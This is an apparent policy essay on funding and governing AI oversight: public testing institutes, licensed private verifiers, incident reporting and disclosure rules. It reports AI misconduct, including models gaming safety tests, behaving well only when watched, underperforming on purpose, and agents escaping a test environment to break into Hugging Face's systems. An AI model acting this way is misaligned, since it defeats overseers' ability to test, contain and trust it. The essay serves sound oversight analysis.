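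The results for AI also depend on how dangerous one thinks it is. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the conditions averaged about 2.7 in nuclear cybersecurity and about 1.4 in accounting and radio devices. Stein and colleagues put AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9, or from a little above accounting to a little above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who expects AI to cause only ordinary commercial harm can follow the same three steps and conclude that private auditors should do nearly everything.

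They found that in several industries, including aviation and medical products, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information and wrote better standards, and private auditors then took over more of the work. Whichever view is right, this suggests starting with more public testing than a country will eventually need, because public bodies that have never done the testing themselves will find it much harder to supervise private auditors well.

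### What has happened since 2024

Governments have followed part of this advice. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified method for measuring advanced models' cyber capabilities. According to a letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026), the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. This is consistent with the three steps for tests that could teach an attacker something.

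But developers have given some of the deepest access to outside organisations they picked themselves, as Anthropic did with METR. These organisations have the skill, which is a reason to use them under the second step, but under the first step somebody else should choose them. No American law gave a public body the same access, so the alternative may have been no deep outside testing at all.

The largest gap in Stein and colleagues' framework concerns government. They define independence as having no conflicts of interest and aiming to serve the public interest, and they say public bodies are independent because the public can scrutinise them. In 2026, the American centre stopped publishing its findings, which removed much of that scrutiny.

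### Government institutes

The strongest objection to public testing is political pressure, and the American centre is now the main example. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would begin reporting to two White House officials, the science director Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary, whose department contains the centre, had invited the two men to help manage it. According to ABC News, two former government officials said in November that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

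Both stories rest on anonymous sources, and neither offers evidence that anyone changed a test result. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening as long as the centre publishes nothing. Publishing nothing harms the centre even if its staff have complete freedom, because nobody has a good reason to rely on results they can't see.

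There is a reasonable case for the change. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to those who decide AI policy. Findings can protect people only if they reach decision-makers. Some observers also think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. But these arguments support sending results to the White House quickly, which the centre could do without the White House managing its staff.

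Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration in June to let the centre publish as much as possible. His letter praised its public reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products. But any government has more reason to publicise flaws in a rival country's models than in its own country's, and most Americans use American models.

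Car safety shows that government testers can publish unwelcome results about domestic companies. ABC News cites the federal agency that crashes new cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The agency doesn't need an American carmaker's permission to publish a poor result, partly because it can buy the car from a dealer. An institute that tests unreleased AI models depends on the developer for access, so it has to worry about offending both the company and its own government.

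The British institute has published much more, including Inspect, an open tool for running evaluations that Stein and colleagues hold up as an example. But it isn't legally independent either, because it is part of the government's science and technology department, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's freedom therefore depends on the goodwill of ministers, although choosing priorities is normal for an elected government and nobody has shown that the institute softened a result.

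The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI institute could likewise be separate from any department that promotes the industry. It would also help to give its director a fixed term and to require the institute to publish every result within, say, 90 days, unless a named official certifies in writing that publication would endanger security. The publication rule is probably more useful than the fixed term, because outsiders can see when the institute breaks it.

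Pay is the other difficulty. Developers can offer several times a government salary, and a new law on independence wouldn't change that. The government-appointed private auditor in Stein and colleagues' table is a way around this, because an institute can hire specialists by the month at market rates without putting them on the civil service pay scale. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts under agreements signed in advance, so the institute doesn't have to run a new tender for each new model.

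### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed a more ambitious role for private firms in a system she calls "regulatory markets". Ordinarily, the government writes detailed rules and inspects companies. Under Hadfield's proposal, it sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, who compete to find the best ways of achieving it. Each developer has to buy oversight from one of these regulators, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, and the government holds the regulators to its safety standards.

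Competition between private regulators could make oversight cheaper without making it less effective. Suppose the government wants fewer than one in 10,000 medical answers from a chatbot to be dangerous. One private regulator might require doctors to read a sample of conversations. Another might find an automated check that works as well for a tenth of the price, and win customers honestly. The government wouldn't need to know in advance which method was better, because it could count the dangerous answers afterwards.

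An unsigned handout by supporters, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, describes the version that American states are considering. Expert bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would develop technical criteria and give a seal of approval to companies that meet them. The handout argues that IVOs could revise their criteria faster than legislators revise laws, and that careful companies would gain an advantage over competitors. An IVO would lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry. Participation would be voluntary for companies, unlike in Hadfield's model.

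#### Three American designs

Lawmakers have adapted the idea in different ways:

| | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | Law, signed in September 2026 | Approved in 2026 |
| Who licenses or approves IVOs | A new under secretary of commerce | The state's Government Operations Agency | The consumer protection department, up to five |
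| Who has to use one | The largest developers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who normally chooses it | The developer | The company | The company |
| What a good result earns | Compliance with the law | Evidence that a court may consider | Some help in court, but no immunity |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has by far the strongest requirements. They would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months and also assess models the company uses only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

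OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Others in the industry objected to what one critic called the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. The IVO requirement would apply only to companies about as large as OpenAI, while somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety policies. This makes it less likely that OpenAI supports the requirement in order to burden smaller rivals.

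California's law is much less strict. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. California also created a registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

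An early version of SB 813 went much further, giving developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Legislators were right to drop this. Immunity would have denied compensation to victims when a certifier was careless, and it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider how good the audit was.

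However, few companies may volunteer. An audit costs money and could uncover something embarrassing, and it would only somewhat improve a company's position in a lawsuit that may never happen. The companies most likely to volunteer are the careful ones, which least need checking. Connecticut's pilot should provide some evidence on this. It covers compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and an institute outside the consumer protection department will evaluate it and make recommendations, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, notes that Virginia has so far ordered only a study of the idea.

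#### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

All three designs normally let the company choose its verifier, so they have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors and the credit rating agencies. Supporters answer that the government can withdraw a bad verifier's licence. That works for the chatbot that gives medical answers, because there are thousands of answers to count, but it works badly for catastrophes, which are rare.

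Suppose a lax IVO approves five AI models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. There is about a 78% chance that none of them causes a disaster in five years, in which case the government would see a record as clean as a careful IVO's. Hadfield's proposal depends on the government being able to observe outcomes, so it suits common harms much better than rare ones.

Another difficulty is that the FRONTIER Act leaves a large judgement to the verifier. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and approve the model, while one that puts it at 10% would calculate a loss of $100 billion and object. Both may be honest, and with present evidence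 neither could prove the other wrong. A developer that knows their views can get its model approved by choosing the first IVO.

Some of the bill's safeguards are good. The IVO has to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. An IVO loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. The under secretary can also order another assessment to reproduce a finding. Random reassessments would resemble the re-checks that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, but the bill lets officials decide when to order them.

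Other provisions weaken these safeguards. An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. This protection has a practical purpose, since few firms would assess a model if one mistake could cost them billions. But it also gives IVOs less reason to be careful, which leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main deterrent. That threat may not be credible when there are few IVOs. If only two held licences, revoking one would leave every large developer with the other. The bill does at least require congressional auditors to report each year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

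The handout proposes that each state license IVOs through its own process and recognise the standards of the others, as with drivers' licences. An IVO could then seek approval in the least demanding state and work in every state, much as Countrywide changed its banking regulator before the financial crisis.

The simplest improvement to the FRONTIER Act would be to have the under secretary assign an IVO to each developer, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. IVOs would still have a reason to develop better methods if those that did good work received more assignments.

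### Tests written inside the industry

Even an independent evaluator may get the wrong answer by using a bad test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI oversight relies on tests shaped by the same competition that produces the models. Developers learn what evaluators look for and train their models towards it. Scores then rise without the models necessarily becoming safer or more useful, much as schools can raise exam results by teaching to the test.

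The essay compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test and reduced the car's pollution only during it. An AI developer could do the same deliberately. The newer danger is that a model might learn to do it without instruction, because training rewards whatever produces a good score.

When a test stops working, the usual response is to write a harder one. The essay accepts that this is necessary but proposes that overseers also study how tests fail. Signs that a test is failing include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and rising scores with no improvement in real use. Every major test would have an expiry date, after which it would count only if someone had shown that it still worked. Several evaluators with different incentives would check one another.

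An overseer could measure part of the problem by comparing a model's scores on the developer's own safety test and on an outsider's version that the developer hasn't seen. Suppose the model's score rises from 80 to 95 over a year on the developer's test, but only from 80 to 82 on the outsider's. Thirteen of the 15 points then probably came from learning the test. Customers would learn more from that gap than from either score, and publishing it would give the developer a reason to stop training so closely to its own test.

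The essay goes too far in treating all tests as bound to decay. A model can't solve a new mathematical problem just by noticing that it is being tested, and a developer that trains hard for a good test of ability may end up with a more able model. Decay is most serious for tests of restraint, which check whether a model will refuse a dangerous request or stay within its instructions. A model can pass those by behaving well only while someone is watching. It could also hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose when tested for it.

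Stein and colleagues expect every type of auditor, including the developer, to help develop tests. Developers know their models best, so they can contribute methods and warn of weaknesses. But if they also see the questions used in the actual test, hiring an independent auditor to run it adds much less than it seems to. For tests of restraint, independence probably matters as much in writing the questions as in marking the answers.

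The essay cites a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring models after release is much less developed than testing them beforehand. Evidence from real use is harder to game than test results, because a model that always behaves well in real use is a safe model. Deployers and the public hold much of that evidence, which is one reason to involve evaluators who don't need a developer's invitation.

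### Nonprofits and universities

Outside testing helped regulators discover Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers from West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen had emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California and federal regulators then pressed the company for an explanation. It confessed in 2015, after they threatened to withhold approval of its new models.

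The engineers could test what they liked, and their jobs didn't depend on Volkswagen. They couldn't make the company do anything, but the regulators could. The official test had failed because its procedure was predictable, so the regulators needed someone to measure the cars differently.

Universities could do something similar for AI models that are already on sale or free to download. They can develop methods on open models for others to use on closed ones, as Stein and colleagues recommend. They also train future evaluators, and they could repeat a sample of other auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. California's law allows academic institutions and nonprofits to become IVOs.

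Universities are less suited to urgent or secret work. Researchers advance by publishing, so confidential findings do little for their careers. A study that takes a year may describe a model the developer has already withdrawn. Many university labs also lack the security to hold an unreleased model. AI companies give some academics grants or computing credits, which can create the same conflicts of interest as an auditor's fee.

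Specialist nonprofits can move faster and pay more than most universities. METR's work on unreleased models suggests that a nonprofit can match the skill of a government institute. The main objection to relying on nonprofits is that their funding is insecure. An organisation with 14 months of funding, as AVERI had in January, can't promise to examine a developer every six months for the next five years. If a nonprofit lost its largest donor, its experienced evaluators might go to work for the developers, taking knowledge that nobody could replace quickly.

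A government could reduce this risk by appointing nonprofits under contracts lasting several years. But a nonprofit that got most of its income this way would become vulnerable to the same political pressure as public institutes. It would be safer to limit government work to perhaps half of the nonprofit's income, so that losing the contract would hurt the organisation but it could survive. It would also be safer to let the nonprofit publish without official approval, except where a finding would help an attacker.

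Using several kinds of evaluator costs more, which would be wasteful for a routine audit but may be worthwhile for the most dangerous models. If three evaluators each have a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw, and they miss flaws independently, the chance that all three miss it is under 3%. If all three run the same tests supplied by the developer, they are likely to miss the same flaws, and the chance stays close to 30%. A second or third evaluator therefore helps most when each writes its own tests and can publish without permission from the others' funders.

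## Who should pay for and run incident reporting and response?

Even three good evaluators will miss some flaws, which people will discover only when something goes wrong. The company whose AI system failed then usually has the most useful information. If it reports the failure, it risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while its rivals and the public get most of the benefit. It may therefore prefer to keep quiet, even when it already has the information and could share it for almost nothing. With testing, by contrast, somebody has to pay to produce the information.

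Suppose an AI agent gets around a developer's safeguards, an engineer stops it, and the developer fixes the fault. If the developer also reports what happened, four other developers each avoid a similar accident and save $3 million, but the reporting developer loses $5 million in legal fees and cancelled contracts. The report would produce a net gain of $7 million, yet the developer has no financial reason to file it. A promise of confidentiality might cut the developer's loss to $500,000, but the developer would still gain nothing by reporting. A government that wants the report has to offer something in return or make reporting compulsory.

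### Paying people to wait

Incident responders also have to be ready before anyone knows when they will be needed. Suppose each of five developers has a serious incident once every two years on average, and each incident occupies a response team for a month. If every developer keeps its own team, each team is idle about 96% of the time. One shared team would be much cheaper, but about one incident in five would have to wait for it. Two shared teams would cost two-fifths as much as five separate ones, and fewer incidents would have to wait, about one in 50 instead of one in 25.

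The saving depends on the incidents being unrelated. If one fault in widely used software hit all five developers in the same week, two teams wouldn't be enough. So each developer still needs a few people who can shut down its systems in the first hours.

A shared team needs a fixed annual income. If it charged for each investigation, it might run out of money in a quiet year, and companies would have another reason not to report. At the $350,000 per person that IFP assumed for the American testing centre, 30 investigators would cost $10.5 million a year, an eighth of what the levy on developers described earlier would raise. The team could spend quiet months running drills and reviewing near-misses.

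### Costs and benefits at each stage

| Stage | Who mostly pays | Who mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer or deployer, and sometimes the victim | The company and possible victims |
| Report | The company that reports | Other developers, regulators and the public |
| Investigate | The company and whoever funds outside investigators | Everyone exposed to a similar failure |
| Contain | The company, and victims who repair their own systems | Victims and the company |
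| Share | Whoever writes and maintains the records | Everyone who can read them |
| Follow up | Developers that have to change their systems | Future users and bystanders |

Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to pay for detection and containment, because a continuing failure may damage their own business. But some of the cost can still fall on others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face also did its own forensic analysis, so the victim paid for part of the detection and investigation.

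The American government's advice covers most of these stages. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits. An event doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into those actions. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

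Under the practices, developers should build ways to stop an agent quickly, run drills, score incidents by severity and open a channel through which outsiders can report problems. They should then preserve evidence, check that containment works before restarting the agents, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. This advice is sensible, but it relies on developers to pay for work that mostly helps other people. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The Hugging Face case lends some support to that criticism, because a voluntary promise to contact victims is of little use until the developer knows it has caused harm.

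Follow-up is the easiest stage to neglect. By the time investigators recommend a change, the public has usually lost interest, and a developer that has never had the same accident may see no reason to pay for the fix.

### Confidential reports and independent investigators in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

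The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had good reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to a body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over handling the reports. The FAA pays for the system and NASA runs it. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, then publish warnings and a searchable database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for anyone who promptly reports an unintentional violation, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

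CSIS attributes the system's success to this bargain, which brings in tens of thousands of reports a year that no regulator would otherwise see. The reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common those hazards are, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It doesn't write aviation rules or fine airlines, so it can criticise the FAA without judging its own work. Congress separated the board from the transport department in 1974. It has roughly 400 staff and costs taxpayers about $140 million a year. The board can demand evidence, and the transport department has to respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Courts can't use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages.

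The board also spends less on standby experts by having aircraft makers and airlines supply specialists to its investigations. Those specialists know the equipment best, but their employers may want to blame someone else, so the board's own staff write the conclusions. AI investigators would face the same problem, since the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer.

### Response teams and the CVE list in computer security

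Computer security is more decentralised. In November 1988, a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet at the time. Within weeks, the American defence department's research agency funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Governments, companies and universities later set up their own computer emergency response teams, usually called CERTs. More than 700 teams now belong to an international forum, FIRST, which charges membership fees.

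Under this system, each employer pays for its own responders, and the shared cost is mainly coordination. Information members exchange in confidence is a club good, while the warnings they publish are public goods. An AI developer could likewise pay for its own emergency team and contribute to a small centre that tells other developers what to look for.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list under contract to CISA, and anyone can use it. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement by an industry group that supports the list, acknowledges that its stability relies heavily on American oversight and funding. The United States is a "privileged group" because it benefits enough from the list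 to pay for it, even though other countries use it for free.

The weakness of relying on one payer became obvious in April 2025, when MITRE disclosed that its contract was about to expire without a renewal. According to The Record, the contract was worth $57.8 million and included an option to extend it until March 2026, which CISA used at the last minute. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that some members of CVE's board launched a separate foundation, citing long-standing worries about tying a global resource to one government.

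CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who said that CVE no longer competed for leftover money and now had a protected place in CISA's budget. But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a board member who repeatedly asked for it. Users therefore have some reassurance that the funding will continue, but no good way to judge whether it is enough.

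The workload is also growing fast. O'Flaherty reported in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) that the list had gained more than 67,000 flaws by mid-September and that forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year. It gained about 40,000 in 2024. If they are right, a fixed budget would provide less than half as much money per flaw in 2026 as in 2024. AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws, so AI developers are adding to the costs of a list they don't have to fund.

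CISA has proposed reforms to the list's governance, participation, data systems and records. Experts were sceptical, partly because CISA hadn't released the baseline measurements needed to check for improvement, according to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. Legislators have also considered giving CVE a firmer legal basis through an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt. A law could avoid much of that problem by guaranteeing funding and an annual public report while leaving the technical rules to the people who run the list.

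### AI incident databases and reporting laws in 2026

The best-known public collections of AI failures are the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both rely heavily on news stories. They help find repeated harms, such as voice-cloning fraud, but miss failures that stay inside a company. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which drew on developers' non-public information, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A database built from news stories would have missed any of these that developers hadn't made public.

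Some American states now require the largest developers to report serious incidents. In California, a developer has 15 days to notify the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. The emergency office must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and members of the public can report incidents too, according to a summary of the law reproduced by Sidley Austin.

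Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 in urgent cases. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the large developers' duties from 1 January 2028. New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

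The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model or loss of control over it if someone dies or suffers bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it is doubtful that the law would have required a report. Most near-misses fall well outside the law's definition.

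#### A two-track database

CSIS proposes a national incident database at NIST. Companies would voluntarily report routine failures, and NIST would remove identifying details, as NASA does for pilots. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, set a reporting threshold and deadline, and protect the reports from lawsuits and public-records requests. A July 2026 industry report with 37 co-authors, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, also recommended a voluntary database at NIST. Fathom, which has an interest in the subject, sponsored CSIS's study, but people with quite different interests also support the idea, including academic critics of the insurance industry.

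CSIS says the voluntary track needs no legislation, but also promises companies a safe harbour. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but NIST has none to waive and can't stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing. Without a law, NIST could offer companies confidentiality but little leniency.

Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a detailed report about a new kind of model might reveal who sent it even without a name. NIST could delay publication and combine several reports into one warning. It could also accept reports from individual employees, as NASA does from individual pilots, so that a company's lawyers wouldn't decide what gets reported.

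An incident database would need to withhold the details of an unfixed software flaw until the people responsible had repaired it. CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than software flaws, because telling people that a chatbot invented a medical billing code doesn't help an attacker. That is true of the billing code, but some AI incidents involve software flaws too. The agents in the Hugging Face case exploited one that nobody had fixed.

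### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

The Hugging Face incident also led to the most detailed public example of an outside investigation. METR had called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and OpenAI agreed to let some in. On 29 July it settled terms with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

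*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, under METR's usual policy, OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. That is roughly fifteen times the cost of the investigators' 18 person-days on site, which would be about $27,000 at IFP's staffing cost. A public investigation team would need a large computing budget as well as salaries.

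The table compares this investigation with the access that METR wants for a full one, as The Decoder describes it.

| | METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |
| Models | Ability to run every model involved | One of the two, but not the main one |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages |
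| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI was generous in some respects. It had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. On the first visits they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the last they received almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The report improved substantially as a result, which is a good reason not to treat a quick first investigation as final.

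But OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact any non-public information. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the quality of the company's response. These are among the most important topics for preventing a repeat. The investigators' report opens with the same assurance about redactions as METR's Frontier Risk Report.

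Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an accident investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry about losing future invitations.

The three investigators also relied on AI to read most of the evidence, because there was far too much for them to read themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Future investigators should at least be able to use a different company's model, though a developer would need assurance that its rival couldn't keep the data.

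### Compulsory or confidential reporting?

Voluntary confidential reporting is better for near-misses. There are many of them, a regulator would struggle to define them all, and the people involved will be more candid if they won't lose their jobs for it. It works less well after a serious accident, when the company has most to lose by reporting.

A legal duty fills that gap only if developers lose more by ignoring it than by complying. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation wouldn't make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to discover the incident. The damage a failed cover-up would do to the developer's reputation might make it worthwhile, but only if discovery is likely. A penalty linked to revenue would deter large companies more strongly.

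A duty to report known incidents can also discourage developers from looking for them, because a developer that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents and have to report more. The law should therefore require basic monitoring and let victims, employees and outside researchers file reports. Regulators should avoid treating a high count as evidence of poor safety, since it may reflect careful monitoring.

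Reports can be compulsory and still be confidential. California exempts individual reports from public-records requests and plans to publish summaries. Compulsory reporting could reasonably be extended to serious control incidents in which nobody was hurt, while near-misses are left to a voluntary system. Keeping reports confidential shouldn't prevent a company from warning victims immediately.

### One central body or several?

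A shared list is most useful when everyone uses the same one. During the CVE crisis, the security executive Casey Ellis warned that rival lists would create "split-standards" and defeat the purpose of having a single reference for each flaw, as Lyons reported. With separate AI databases, one incident could likewise be counted more than once or described so differently that nobody notices a pattern.

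But one body can lose its funding or its users' trust. The Stack reported that Luxembourg's response centre launched a decentralised numbering system during the crisis, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own. These alternatives give users some protection if the American list fails. The best compromise is probably a common format and numbering system that several organisations can use, with complete copies of the public records in more than one country. CVE already works partly this way, because hundreds of approved companies and other bodies assign numbers themselves.

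Incident response has to be spread across companies, because only the company running an agent can shut it down within minutes. Somebody still has to decide who does what when an incident involves more than one company. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

The body that receives confidential reports should be separate from any regulator that could punish the people who file them. NIST meets that condition better than a state attorney general, although its AI centre's closeness to the White House may worry some companies. Investigators of serious accidents need a legal right to evidence and the freedom to criticise both developers and regulators, so they should be separate from NIST's testing centre too. Otherwise they might have to investigate a model with a flaw that their own colleagues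 had missed in testing.

Developers should pay for their own monitoring, shutdown systems and evidence, because these are costs of running a potentially dangerous product. A levy could cover the standby investigators. Taxes are the better source for the shared database, because it also has to record failures of freely downloadable models and of products from companies that no longer exist. Several governments could share the cost, so that a budget dispute in one country wouldn't threaten a database the others depend on.

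## How do transparency and accountability rules affect the supply of oversight?

Laws can change how much oversight people supply without funding it. Transparency rules give outsiders information about an AI system or its developer. Accountability rules attach consequences, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a lost contract, to what outsiders find. Transparency and accountability can each exist without the other. A developer might publish an alarming test result that nobody has the power to act on, or a regulator might fine a developer based on a confidential report.

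Transparency and accountability rules usually aim to increase oversight, but they can reduce it. A developer that has to publish whatever its tests find may decide to run fewer tests. One that fears lawsuits has reason to buy more checks, but also to keep warnings out of writing, because a court might read them later.

### Will developers disclose without a law?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why companies might voluntarily reveal the quality of their products. Suppose five developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 for safety, and customers pay more for a higher score. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average score of 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then realise that the three silent developers average only 30, so the one with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the one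 with 30 also publishes. Customers can then infer that the only silent developer has the lowest score.

This argument assumes that customers can check a published score cheaply. If proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of 15 points, the developer with 30 would end up with 15 by publishing, but customers would credit it with 20 if it stayed silent. It therefore stays silent, and two developers' scores remain unpublished. If the cost is 25 points, the developer with 50 stays silent as well.

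Even when a product is simple, some sellers may not disclose what's in it voluntarily. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. The low-fat dressings already carried labels, but most of the fattier ones didn't. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once they had to carry labels, so shoppers evidently hadn't fully inferred from the missing labels how fatty those dressings were.

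An AI model's safety is much harder to check than the fat in a salad dressing. If customers can't check it at all, the developer with 10 can make the same claims as the one with 90, so a good developer gains little by proving itself. Customers also may not know whether a silent developer got a bad result or never ran the test, which protects the silent developer and gives it a reason not to test.

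The Hugging Face case suggests that a public account can differ widely from what investigators learn. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on this, and the two counts may use different definitions. If the allegation is right, customers who relied on the public figure knew of about a third of the incidents, and it took a state investigation to uncover the rest.

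### Someone has to read what developers publish

Publishing a safety report creates a public good, but an expert still has to spend time reading it and testing its claims. A good report makes that work easier by describing the developer's tests and their results. Even then, the report may have little effect if nobody pays the expert.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they say. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen the verification side, meaning its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

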